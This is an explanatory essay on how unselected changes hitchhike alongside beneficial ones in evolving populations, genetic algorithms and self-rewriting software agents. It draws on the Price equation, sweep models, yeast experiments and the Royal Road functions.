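# Hitchhiking and bloat: how unselected changes survive in evolved programs and self-modifying agents

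## How can a change survive selection without being selected?

In evolutionary theory, hitchhiking is the spread of a change that descendants inherit along with a beneficial one, whatever effect the change itself has. Population geneticists named it in 1974 to describe genes on a chromosome. It can also happen wherever selection keeps or discards several changes together, including in computer programs that an algorithm breeds and AI agents that edit their own code. Bloat, a related problem in evolved programs, is growth in a program's size without a matching gain in fitness, meaning success at leaving copies.

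Suppose a software agent built on a language model rewrites part of its own code in a single edit. The edit adds a better search tool, which raises the agent's benchmark score by 6 points, and a faulty retry loop, which repeats steps it should abandon and lowers it by 2. The evaluator, the test or benchmark that scores each candidate, runs the new version as a whole and returns a gain of 4. The acceptance test, the rule that decides from the score whether to keep a modified version, requires only that the score go up, so both changes stay. Every later version starts from code that contains the loop. The loop is a hitchhiker, and the search tool is its carrier change.

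This is possible when the evaluator judges the changes together and later versions inherit them together. If the agent had submitted the tool and the loop as separate edits, the evaluator would have scored the tool +6 and the loop −2, and the loop would have been rejected. If the edit goes in whole but later versions can lose one part and keep the other, some descendant will eventually have the tool without the loop, score 2 points more than its relatives and probably displace them. Linkage is the geneticists' term for the tendency of two changes to pass to descendants together. It is complete where nothing recombines or separates the changes, as when each version copies its parent's code.

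Judging changes in bundles can reject good changes as well as accept bad ones, depending on the sizes of their effects. If the loop had lowered the score by 7 points, the total would have been −1, and the acceptance test would have rejected the search tool along with the loop.

A hitchhiking change can be harmful because it lowers the score, as the retry loop does, or because it does damage the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, the same edit might also delete the agent's error logs, which would make later faults harder to trace without changing the score. To the evaluator, that deletion is a neutral change, one with no effect on the measured score or on reproduction. Splitting the edit in two and scoring each part would expose the retry loop but not the missing logs.

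### How programs evolve, and how an agent rewrites itself

Evolutionary search over programs repeats a cycle of variation, scoring and selection. It starts with a population of perhaps a few hundred programs, written by a person or generated at random. The algorithm makes variants by mutation, which alters one program at some point, and by crossover, which makes a new program by exchanging parts between two parents. In some recent systems, a language model writes the variants instead. The evaluator runs each variant on a set of test cases and gives it a score. Selection favours high scorers, for example by drawing a handful of programs at random and copying the best of them, and the copies become the parents of the next round. A run may last hundreds of rounds, and a program's lineage is the chain of parents from it back to the first one. The algorithm scores whole programs rather than individual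 lines of code, so a line lasts as long as the programs that contain it keep being copied.

An agent that writes its own next version goes through the same cycle. It consists of a language model with fixed weights and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The agent reads its harness and writes an edit, the evaluator scores the new version, and the acceptance test either keeps it or restores the old one. Variation is no longer blind, because the model proposes edits that are meant to help and may also find and repair an old fault. But one edit can change dozens of places in the harness, and a single score determines whether all those changes are kept. If each version has one parent and there is no crossover, linkage is complete until a later edit happens to remove the hitchhiker. Because the agent writes its own edits, a faulty retry loop may spoil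 the next edit as well as the benchmark run.

### Four histories of a surviving change

Suppose a programmer finds the same line in every program of a population that has evolved for a thousand rounds. Selection may have favoured the line because it raised the scores of programs that had it. Or the line may have hitchhiked, which means that a beneficial change elsewhere in the same program spread rapidly to the whole population (a selective sweep) and took the line with it because the two were linked.

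The third route is drift, which is change in frequency by chance alone. When several programs are equally good, the algorithm copies some rather than others by chance, and a neutral change in one program out of 100 has a one in 100 chance of ending up in all of them. A noisy benchmark adds more chance, since a version can pass the acceptance test on one lucky run. Drift is easy to confuse with hitchhiking because in both cases the change spreads for reasons other than its own effect. But a hitchhiker tends to keep rising while its carrier change is still spreading, whereas a neutral change that rose by drift in one round is, on average, no more likely to rise than to fall in the next.

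Finally, the line may never have spread at all, because the first program already contained it. If the programmer left a useless routine in that program, every descendant may have inherited it, in which case no version without it ever competed. Attributing every useless line at the end of a run to evolution would wrongly include these lines.

Which of the four histories a line has doesn't determine whether it is useful now. A workaround that raised the score in round 40 does nothing once round 300 has replaced the component it worked around. Although selection favoured it, the workaround is now inert code, or an intron, which a programmer can remove without changing what the program does on the evaluated inputs. A hitchhiker can also become useful if later code comes to depend on it.

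This sorting depends on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection for a trait as meaning that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it. He illustrates this with a toy that sorts objects through round holes. If all the round pieces are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red pieces fall through, but they do so because they are round, so there is selection of red pieces and selection for roundness.

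Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that nature supports such a distinction. As Sober (2010) reconstructs their argument in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, a claim that selection favoured one of two perfectly correlated traits depends on what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately. Only a selecting mind or a law about selection could make such a claim true, and they held that nature has neither. Their example was the heart, which makes a thumping noise in every animal in which it pumps blood. Sober answers that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal claim, and that biologists test such claims by experiment, just as a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice made him tipsy. He also thinks that the mathematical models of evolutionary biology can serve in place of the missing laws. The objection is even weaker for programs than for hearts,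 since anyone with the code can delete the retry loop and run the benchmark again.

The heart example also shows that not every correlated trait is a hitchhiker. Sober distinguishes traits that are correlated because one gene has both effects from traits that are correlated because neighbouring genes are inherited together, and only the second case is hitchhiking. If the new search tool also makes the agent slower, the slowness is a side effect of the tool, and no edit can remove it while leaving the tool unchanged. The retry loop can hitchhike because it is a separate piece of code.

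### The Price equation

A short piece of algebra gives the size of the change that selection produces in any trait, hitchhiker or not. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced it as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genes as the first application. Let *z* be the value of some trait in each parent, *w* the number of copies that the parent leaves, and *w̄* the average number of copies. If every copy is faithful, the mean of the trait changes by

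Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The derivation takes two steps. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to its *w*, so the new mean of the trait is the average of *w* times *z*, divided by *w̄*. Subtract the old mean, and what remains is the covariance divided by *w̄*.

Take four programs that contain different amounts of inert code:

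| Program | Inert lines (z) | Copies left (w) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The programs average 5 inert lines and 1 copy each. They differ from those means by +5, +1, −1 and −5 lines and by +1, +1, −1 and −1 copies. The products are 5, 1, 1 and 5, which sum to 12, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 3. (The divisor is four, not three, because the programs are the whole population, not a sample.) The mean number of inert lines should therefore rise from 5 to 8, even though no inert line helped any program do anything. A direct count gives the same result: the next generation has two programs with 10 inert lines and two with 6.

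The equation does not explain why programs with more inert lines left more copies. A and B may descend from an ancestor that found a better sorting method and happened to contain a lot of padding, in which case the padding hitchhiked. The evaluator may have awarded points for length by mistake, in which case selection favoured the padding itself, even though it was inert. Or the algorithm may have picked two of the four programs at random. The covariance is 3 in all three cases. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) also writes the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts copies from the trait. Here the variance is 13 and the slope is 3/13, so each additional inert line is associated with about 0.23 more copies, but causes none of them if the padding hitchhiked. The same form explains why the useless routine that was there from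 the start survived. A trait that every program shares has no variance, so selection cannot change its mean.

Chance is the easiest of the rival explanations to remove. The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* warns that luck can inflate the covariance, and Gardner's remedy is to let *w* stand for a program's expected number of copies instead of its actual number. If two winners are drawn by lot from four programs, the six possible pairs would give new mean numbers of inert lines of 8, 7, 5, 5, 3 and 2. These average 5, the same as the population's starting mean. Each program's expected number of copies is one, so expected copies do not covary with inert lines. The remedy requires knowing how the lottery works or repeating the run many times, and it still does not distinguish hitchhiking from selection for the trait.

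Faithful copying is an assumption, and programs often break it. The full equation, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, adds a transmission term for differences between parents and their offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here E means the average over the parents, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. Suppose a clean-up step deletes half the inert lines from every copy. The offspring of A then have 5 inert lines and those of B have 3. The selection term is still +3, but the transmission term is −4, so mean inert code falls from 5 to 4. An agent that rewrites itself can have a large transmission term of either sign, because its next version is a revision that may add or remove code.

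Some theorists think the equation is too uninformative to be useful. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring one more goal than its opponent. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but replies that identities are useful when they reveal relations that were hard to see. Gardner values it as a definition of selection but concedes that it predicts nothing without a model of the particular case. So the table gives no reason to expect another rise of 3 lines in the next round, since the covariance may be different by then. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the same point about songs that people learn from one another.

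### Telling a hitchhiker from its carrier

The equation treats the two changes in the agent's edit alike. If the loop counts as 0 in the old version and 1 in the new one, and the old version leaves no copies while the new one leaves two, then the covariance is 0.5, the average number of copies is 1, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 1. The calculation for the search tool uses the same numbers. Regression can't divide the 4 points between tool and loop either, because the two never occur apart. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that such a partition is pure algebra, and that making a causal claim requires choosing a what-if comparison and what to hold fixed in it. He draws a parallel with backpropagation, the method engineers use to work out how each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, and argues that natural selection assigns credit to genes in a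 similar way. That is plausible for a gene that recombination has placed in many genomes, but the loop is completely linked to the tool, so it gets the same credit.

An experiment can separate them. When two genes always occur together, Sober writes, geneticists knock out one, then the other, then both. The counterpart for programs is ablation, or removing one component and measuring what changes. In the invented case, the tool alone gives +6, the loop alone −2 and the two together +4, so the loop lowers the score by 2 points whether or not the tool is present.

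The effects of real components may not simply add up. Suppose the search tool often times out, and the tool alone gives only +3, while the loop alone still gives −2 and the pair +4. The loop harms the old agent but adds a point to an agent that already has the tool, because it repeats failed searches. Deleting it from the accepted version would lower the score, so it is not a hitchhiker in that version. An ablation must therefore start from the accepted version, and its result holds for that version and that benchmark.

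## How strong is hitchhiking in living populations?

A programmer who suspects the retry loop can cut it out. In plants and animals, sexual reproduction can randomly separate two mutations that began on the same chromosome, because parents pass on chromosomes that mix pieces of the two they inherited. A hitchhiker therefore spreads with its carrier only until the two are separated. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh calculated how far it spreads in the 1974 paper that named the process.

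### A sweep on a recombining chromosome

The model concerns diploid organisms, which have two copies of each chromosome. When these organisms make eggs or sperm, the two copies swap segments, a process called recombination. The recombination rate *r* between two positions is the probability that a swap separates them in one generation. It is nearly zero for adjacent positions and one half for positions on different chromosomes.

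A beneficial mutation arises once, on a chromosome that already has a particular set of neutral variants. If the mutation spreads, the variants nearest to it spread too, while recombination replaces the more distant ones with variants from other chromosomes. After the sweep, the population is nearly uniform around the beneficial mutation, but farther along the chromosome it is about as varied as it was before.

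Stephan (2021), in *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, restates the model with a fitness gain of *s* for each copy of the beneficial allele (an allele is one version of a gene), so that an individual with two copies gains 2*s*. If *x* is the allele's frequency, it grows at the rate

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

per generation. Now take a chromosome that has the allele at the end of the sweep, and trace a neutral position on it backwards in time. In each generation, there is a probability of *r*(1 − *x*) that the position came from a chromosome without the beneficial allele. Adding up (1 − *x*) over the whole sweep gives ln(1/x₀)/*s*, where x₀ is the allele's frequency at the start. The probability that the position stayed with the allele throughout is then

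q = e^(−r·ln(1/x₀)/s) = x₀^(r/s)

Geneticists measure variation by heterozygosity, the probability that two randomly chosen chromosomes differ at a given position. Two chromosomes must match after the sweep if both inherited the position from the original chromosome, which has probability q². Otherwise they are as likely to differ as they were before. So the fraction of heterozygosity that survives is about

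1 − x₀^(2r/s)

which is also what Stephan's more general result reduces to for a neutral position.

The formula does not apply to the allele's first few generations, when chance matters more than selection. Stephan puts the lowest usable starting frequency, x₀, at about 5/(2*Ns*), where *N* is the number of individuals. With 250,000 individuals and *s* = 0.01, x₀ is 0.001. If *r* is one hundredth of *s*, the exponent is 0.02 and 13% of the variation survives. If *r* is one tenth of *s*, the exponent is 0.2 and 75% survives. In humans, where recombination separates neighbouring DNA letters about once in 100 million generations, these values of *r* correspond to distances of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 letters.

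The same *q* also determines the final frequency of a single hitchhiker. If the original chromosome had a neutral variant that was also present on 5% of the others, the variant ends the sweep at a frequency of 94% in the first case and 53% in the second. Stronger selection carries a longer stretch of chromosome with it, because the sweep ends sooner and recombination has fewer generations to act. Without recombination, *q* is 1 and no earlier variation survives. Stephan notes that in bacteria a sweep may remove variation from an entire chromosome. The same may happen to programs that copy all their code from one parent.

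Common monkeyflowers (*Mimulus guttatus*) at a copper mine carry a hitchhiking allele that kills some of the offspring they produce with plants from elsewhere. The allele sits close to a gene that selection favoured at the mine. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* applies the Maynard Smith and Haigh model to this case. Mining began in the 1860s, so the simulated sweep had to be nearly complete within 150 generations. Neutral alleles that started at 5% rose to high frequency if they were within 0.5 centimorgans of the favoured gene, a recombination rate of about 0.005. The model could treat the lethal allele as neutral because its harm appears only in crosses with other populations. In that respect it resembles the deleted error logs in the agent's edit.

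### When nothing separates the two changes

A harmful mutation can hitchhike too, and the calculation is simplest in a haploid population, whose members have one copy of each gene and do not recombine. Motoo Kimura derived the probability that a single new mutation with effect *s* on fitness will fix, meaning that it spreads to every member of a population of size *N*. In its haploid form, the formula is

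P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a neutral mutation, which spreads only by drift, *P* is 1/*N*. If two mutations are completely linked and their effects add up, *s* is the sum. For *N* = 1,000 the results are:

| What arises in one individual | Net effect on fitness | Probability of fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A mutation costing 1% | −1% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| A neutral mutation | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
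| A mutation worth 5% | +5% | 9.5% |
| The 5% benefit with a 1% cost | +4% | 7.7% |
| The 5% benefit with a 5% cost | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The 5% benefit with a 6% cost | −1% | about 4 in 100 billion |

Linkage to the mutation with the 5% benefit makes the harmful mutation nearly two billion times as likely to fix, while the beneficial one becomes only about a fifth less likely to fix. As with the agent's edit, selection acts on the sum of the two effects, so once the harm reaches 5%, the pair can spread only by luck.

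The table covers only the case where the two mutations are already together, and it leaves out competition from relatives that have the benefit without the harm. Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, model both this competition and how the mutations come together. They call the beneficial mutation a driver and the harmful hitchhiker a passenger, as cancer researchers do. In their model of a haploid population without recombination, a driver may arise in an individual that already has the passenger, or the passenger may arise among the driver's descendants while they are still rare.

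In either case, the passenger has limited time. Its frequency relative to otherwise identical individuals without it declines at a rate equal to its cost, so a mutation costing 1% typically lasts about 100 generations and one costing 0.01% about 10,000. It can fix only if its lineage becomes the ancestor of the whole population before selection removes it. When sweeps are rare enough to happen one at a time, Good and Desai find that harmful mutations fix at the following fraction of the neutral rate:

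[1 − (s_d/s_b)²] / [1 + s_d/(2N·U_b·s_b)]

Here s_d is how much the passenger reduces fitness, s_b is how much the driver increases it, and U_b is the number of beneficial mutations per genome per generation. The fraction is zero when s_d ≥ s_b.

In one case from their simulations, the population has 10 million individuals, and driver mutations that raise fitness by 1% arise once per billion births. A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.02% then fixes half as often as a neutral one. The rate falls to 17% of the neutral rate for a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1%, and to 3% for one that lowers it by 0.5%, although both reductions are well below the drivers' benefit. In a population of 1 million, the mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% fixes at only 2% of the neutral rate. A greater number of harmful mutations therefore accumulate in the larger population, because sweeps are more frequent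 there. Drift alone would have the opposite effect.

In still larger populations, several sweeps are under way at once. It then takes about ln(s_b/U_b)/s_b generations to decide a lineage's fate, and this time hardly depends on population size. For drivers that raise fitness by 1% and arise once in 100,000 births, this is roughly 700 generations, so passengers begin to have real difficulty fixing when they reduce fitness by around 0.14%.

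This time limit depends on competition from relatives without the passenger. An agent that keeps only one current version of its code has no such relatives, so it may retain more serious hitchhikers than a large population of microbes would.

### How a hitchhiker and its carrier part

Recombination can separate a harmful mutation from the beneficial one it hitchhikes with, either during the sweep or after it. Descendants with only the beneficial mutation will then probably replace those with both, if they survive their first few generations. In four yeast populations that mated every 90 generations, 16% of the mutations that became common enough to detect went on to fix, compared with 78% in four populations that never mated. Some mutations that fixed without mating were measurably harmful. Of those that fixed with mating, only one looked harmful. It was in the gene *MET2*, and it lowered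 fitness in the ancestral strain but raised it in the evolved strain.

Without recombination, a population can recover only through a mutation that reverses the harmful one or another that compensates for it. Suppose one birth in a billion carries an exact reversal. The reversal raises fitness by about 1%, so it has a 2% chance of fixing. In a population of a billion, a reversal that goes on to fix would take about 50 generations to arise on average, but in a population of 1,000 it would take about 50 million.

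*Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* argues that such reversals matter in the bacteria that live in people. In its simulations where selection only removed harmful mutations, around 10% of the alleles in an average genome were harmful after a million years, even with an effective population of a billion and one generation a day. That would create many opportunities for beneficial reversals. Adaptive sweeps also occur in these bacteria, and according to the paper, harmful mutations should hitchhike to fixation with them.

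### What yeast experiments measured

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) tracked hitchhiking directly in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*. They had grown about 600 populations of haploid yeast in a rich medium for 1,000 generations and sequenced 40 of them, 14 with about a million cells and 26 with about 100,000. They sampled each of the 40 populations twelve times, about 80 generations apart, so they could track any mutation that reached a frequency of about 10%. They chose populations in which a genetic marker had already been seen to pass that frequency in an earlier study, so the 40 may not be typical of the 600.

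Lang and colleagues found 1,020 mutations, of which 253 fixed. Few rose alone; most belonged to groups of functionally unrelated mutations, called cohorts, that appeared together and stayed at nearly the same frequency as they rose or fell. The early growth of the whole lineage relative to the rest of its population predicted a mutation's success. Among mutations whose lineages grew equally fast at first, a neutral one was as likely to fix as a strongly beneficial one.

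To find the drivers, they looked for genes that had mutated in several populations independently. If the 723 mutations within genes had fallen at random on yeast's 5,799 genes, about two genes would have had three or more. Instead, 24 did, and mutations in those genes fixed 37% of the time, compared with 23% for other mutations that altered a protein. The type of mutation also pointed to selection. Synonymous mutations, which alter the DNA but not the protein, are likely to be neutral. They made up 19% of the mutations in genes that had mutated only once but less than 1% of those in the 24 repeatedly mutated genes.

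Such counts can show that selection probably favours changes to a gene, but not what one particular mutation did. Lang and colleagues tested three mutations in a population where they had risen in frequency together. By generation 545, cells sampled from it were on average 4.3% fitter than their ancestor. They crossed three of these cells with the ancestor, which shuffled the mutations, and measured the fitness of 80 offspring with different combinations. The mutations in *GAS1* and *STE12* were beneficial, while the one in *ELO1* had no effect on fitness and had fixed as a neutral hitchhiker. The cross serves the same purpose as an ablation. Its result agrees with the counts, since *GAS1* had mutated in three populations and *STE12* in nine, but *ELO1* in only one.

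In *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017) extended this approach to 116 mutations from 11 evolved lineages. They made pools of recombined offspring, in which each mutation occurred alongside many combinations of the others. As such a pool grows, beneficial mutations become more common, harmful ones become rarer, and neutral ones stay about as common as before. Nearly 80% of the mutations had no discernible effect on fitness, and less than 1% were harmful.

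The 80% figure is the best of these estimates of how much hitchhiking occurs, although it covers only mutations that became common enough to detect in laboratory populations of one species. The low figure for harmful mutations is less certain. Good and Desai expect the harmful passengers that fix most often to reduce fitness by only a fraction of a percent, so some of them may be among the mutations with no discernible effect.

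The study also found 31 cohorts, a third of which had no identifiable driver. A driver may have been too weak to measure or a type of mutation that the sequencing missed, such as an extra copy of a gene. Some mutations' benefits also depend on which other mutations are present. Buskirk and colleagues found that mutations in *HSL7* and *KEL1*, which had arisen together, gave a larger advantage jointly than the sum of their separate effects, so testing each mutation alone would have underestimated both.

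Later work suggests that harmful hitchhikers can be much more common in other settings. *Mistranslation Reduces Mutation Load in Evolving Proteins through Negative Epistasis* reports a 2021 experiment on populations of a fluorescent protein. Of 14 mutations that had reached high frequency in only one population, the researchers classified ten as harmful because they were less common than expected after the second phase of evolution. They proposed that such mutations had become common by hitchhiking, but did not separate each one from its supposed carrier. Nine of the ten came from populations that had moved from cells that make few errors when building proteins to cells that make many, so the move may have made some of them harmful.

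### Telling a driver from a passenger

Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, point out that a mutation's presence in every member of a successful population is poor evidence that it was useful. To measure what changes to each gene could do, they grew yeast strains in competition under three kinds of nutrient shortage. Each strain had one gene deleted or amplified, and together the strains covered almost every gene. Most of the changes were neutral or harmful, but about 500 increased fitness. Such a catalogue can identify plausible drivers among the mutations of an evolved population, but it cannot settle a particular case, because the mutation that evolved may not have the same effect as deleting or amplifying the whole gene.

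Looking for repeated mutations has a different weakness, since it can miss a driver in a gene that rarely mutates. Lang said in a news report, *Large-scale study of adaptation in yeast could help explain the evolution* (2017), that his group's earlier searches had missed drivers that were rare or had small effects. According to the report, cancer researchers often rely on such searches to find the mutations that drive tumours. The most direct evidence comes from separating the mutations by crossing strains, or putting one mutation into an otherwise unchanged strain, and then comparing the growth of cells with and without a given mutation.

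Evidence for hitchhiking in human genomes is indirect. Chun and Fay (2011), in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, compared regions that showed signs of a recent sweep with other regions. The swept regions had fewer neutral variants that change a protein but a similar number of harmful ones, so their ratio of harmful to neutral variants was higher. Simulated hitchhiking also raised this ratio. Chun and Fay conclude that sweeps eliminate some harmful alleles and make others more common. Their comparison of whole regions does not identify which harmful variant rose with which beneficial one.

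### Background selection and Hill–Robertson interference

Reduced variation can have causes other than a sweep. In the late 1980s, geneticists found unusually little variation in parts of the fruit fly genome where recombination is rare, and hitchhiking seemed to explain it. Brian Charlesworth and colleagues proposed another explanation, background selection, in which selection removes constantly arising harmful mutations along with the neutral variants linked to them. Like sweeps, this process reduces variation most where recombination is rare, but it needs no beneficial mutation. Stephan describes the relative importance of the two processes as unresolved and adds that a temporary fall in population size can leave similar traces. He also notes that some geneticists now use "hitchhiking" for both processes, a broader sense than the one used here.

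Hill–Robertson interference, which William Hill and Alan Robertson described in 1966, is a broader idea than hitchhiking. When selection acts on several linked positions, it is less effective at each of them. A harmful mutation may hitchhike to fixation, as in the table above, or a beneficial mutation may disappear because it arose in an individual with serious faults. Two beneficial mutations may also arise in separate lineages that then compete, which is called clonal interference in populations that do not recombine.

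One of Lang and colleagues' populations shows how this can happen. A lineage with a mutation in *SPC3* began to spread within the first 300 generations, but then declined as a lineage with mutations in *WHI2* and *ROT2* spread. The *SPC3* lineage partly recovered after gaining a mutation in *YUR1*, and it outcompeted its rival when it acquired its own mutation in *WHI2*. The rival lineage died out, along with its mutations in two genes that Lang and colleagues had found repeatedly mutated.

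Harmful mutations can slow adaptation even if they never fix. Good and Desai find that when a harmful mutation lowers fitness by more than a driver raises it, the driver can succeed only in individuals without that mutation. If such mutations lower fitness by 2% and arise in one birth in 1,000, about 5% of the population has one at any time, and beneficial mutations fix about 5% less often. While sweeps remain rare, the harmful mutations that slow adaptation most are those that lower fitness by about as much as the drivers raise it, but these almost never hitchhike to fixation. Counting the harmful mutations left in the final population would therefore miss this effect.

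### Hitchhikers that change the mutation rate

A mutator allele, which in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* is often a broken DNA-repair gene, raises the mutation rate of the whole genome. Most of the extra mutations that affect fitness are harmful, but the allele also makes a cell more likely to gain a beneficial mutation, and without recombination the two spread together. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, three of twelve *E. coli* populations had become mutators by generation 10,000. *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution* describes a simulation that tests the effect of this hitchhiking by resetting the proportion of mutators every generation to the level expected without it. The reset slowed adaptation under some conditions. It made no difference when the effects of mutations depended heavily on one another, probably because beneficial mutations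 then did not follow each other quickly enough for mutators to build up.

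## Does hitchhiking happen when computers do the evolving?

Computer scientists encountered hitchhiking in the early 1990s, in experiments designed to show the value of crossover in genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of 0s and 1s. John Holland, who devised genetic algorithms, had argued that they work by assembling building blocks. Selection multiplies the strings that contain a short run of good bits, and crossover joins runs from different parents in one string. Holland, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest built a problem on which this should have worked almost perfectly.

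### The Royal Road functions

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, divided a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. On the same condition, each of the four pairs of neighbouring blocks earns a bonus of 16 points, each half of the string earns 32 and the whole string earns 64, for a maximum score of 256.

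They expected crossover to build the complete string quickly by joining blocks into pairs, pairs into halves, and the two halves into the whole. They expected hill climbing, which changes a single string one bit at a time, to do poorly because many bits must be right before the score improves.

The first results agreed with both expectations. The algorithm kept 128 strings, crossed 70% of the pairs of parents at one random point, and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.005. Across 50 runs, it took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. The hill climber never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations, and its best score was 38% of the maximum.

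Mitchell and her co-authors then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, and the average fell from 590 generations to 427. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The researchers had expected the change to slow the algorithm down, because the bonuses were supposed to act as stepping stones.

Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to hitchhiking. A string that completes a pair of blocks scores 32, against 8 for a string with a single block, so its descendants take over the population. All the other bits in that string spread too, including many 0s in unfinished blocks. In a typical run they plotted, the share of strings with the completed pair rose quickly, while the share with a completed block somewhere else fell, sometimes to zero, so that the algorithm had to discover that block again.

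### A sweep on a twelve-bit string

A made-up string with three blocks of four bits makes the loss easier to follow. Each complete block scores 4, and completing the first two earns a bonus of 8.

| String | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 0101 0100 | 4 |
| B | 0110 1111 0010 | 4 |
| C | 0100 0110 1111 | 4 |
| D | 1111 1111 0010 | 16 |

D is a child of A and B, with A's first four bits and B's last eight. It inherited three wrong bits at the end along with B's complete middle block. Those three 0s are neutral changes, because an incomplete block scores nothing however many of its bits are correct.

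Suppose a population has one copy of D, 25 copies of C and 74 other strings that score 4, and every string leaves copies in proportion to its score. D's descendants quadruple each generation relative to the rest. If nothing else happens, they make up 91% of the population after five generations, and after six the expected number of copies of C is below one. Nearly every string now ends in 0010, so mutation must turn those three 0s into 1s to finish a block that a quarter of the population had already completed.

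Crossover could have prevented this. If D and C exchange everything after the eighth bit, one child consists of twelve 1s. But only one of the eleven possible cutting points gives that result, and the cross has to happen while C survives. Without the bonus, D would score 8 and its descendants would only double relative to the rest, so C would last about twelve generations instead of six. That is how removing a reward can speed up the search. (In the real experiment sweeps were slower than this, because no string could expect more than 1.5 copies per generation.)

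As in the genetic sweep model, wrong bits close to a completed block are the hardest to remove, because few cutting points separate them from the block. Mitchell and her co-authors reported in a later paper that the delay was worst for blocks near one that was already complete.

### Why a simple hill climber did better

The genetic algorithm had beaten hill climbing in an early comparison, but in 1993 Forrest and Mitchell tried three other hill climbers on a variant of the problem, and one of them beat it easily. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest repeated the comparison on R1, the simplest Royal Road function, which awards 8 points for each complete block and no bonuses. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the string of 64 1s, while the winning climber needed 6,179.

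This climber, random-mutation hill climbing, starts with one random string. It flips one bit at random and keeps the new string unless the score has fallen. The two losing climbers kept a new string only if the score had risen, and neither found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the difference to plateaus, large sets of neighbouring strings with the same score. On R1, most single flips leave the score unchanged, so a climber that accepts only higher scores soon gets stuck and has to restart from another random string. A climber that also accepts equal scores can keep changing the string until it happens to complete a block.

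The expected time for this wandering is easy to work out. Completing one block of eight bits takes 301.2 evaluations on average if every flip lands in that block. The climber begins with eight unfinished blocks, any of which will do, so the first success also takes about 301 evaluations. After that, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and is wasted, and the proportion of wasted flips increases with every further success. The last block takes about 2,410 evaluations, because only one flip in eight lands in it. The total is

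301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the measured average.

Hitchhiking cannot hurt this climber the way it hurts the genetic algorithm, because there is only one string, and completing a block never displaces a rival that had completed a different one. The 0s in unfinished blocks stay free to change, since flipping them never lowers the score. The evaluator also scores each flip separately, just as it would score the search tool and the retry loop separately if the agent in the earlier example submitted them as two edits.

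It is less clear how much of the tenfold gap comes from hitchhiking. Mitchell and colleagues blame it "at least in part" for the algorithm's slowness, but they did not run R1 with only hitchhiking removed. Howard and Sheppard (2004) revisited the question in *The Royal Road Not Taken* and noted that researchers had offered several explanations. The evidence that hitchhiking occurred is stronger, because the 1992 plots show completed blocks disappearing as others spread.

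### The idealised genetic algorithm

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest analysed an imaginary genetic algorithm to find out how fast one could be if nothing hitchhiked. The algorithm is given the target blocks in advance. At each step it generates a random string and checks it for those blocks. It stores the first string that contains any. Whenever a later string contains a block that the stored one lacks, the algorithm immediately crosses the two so that the stored string has every block found so far.

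Wrong bits may enter the stored string along with a block, but they do no harm because the algorithm never uses that string as a template for new ones. Each new string is random in all 64 positions, so 0s can't become common at any position.

For *N* blocks of *K* bits, a random string contains a given block with probability p = 1/2^K. The probability that the block has turned up within *t* strings is 1 − (1 − p)^t, and the probability that all *N* have is

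[1 − (1 − p)^t]^N

From this it follows that the average number of strings needed is about

2^K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For R1, with eight blocks of eight bits, that is about 700.

| Method on R1 | Average evaluations |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, measured | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climber, measured | 6,179 |
| Random-mutation hill climber, predicted | 6,549 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm, predicted | about 700 |

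The idealised algorithm is faster than the hill climber by a factor of roughly *N*, because each new random string tests all the blocks at once, while a single flip tests only one. The real genetic algorithm needed almost 90 times as many evaluations as the ideal. Nobody could use the ideal version on a real problem, since anyone who knew the right blocks would already have the solution. It is meant to provide a lower limit on the number of evaluations and suggest what a real algorithm should imitate.

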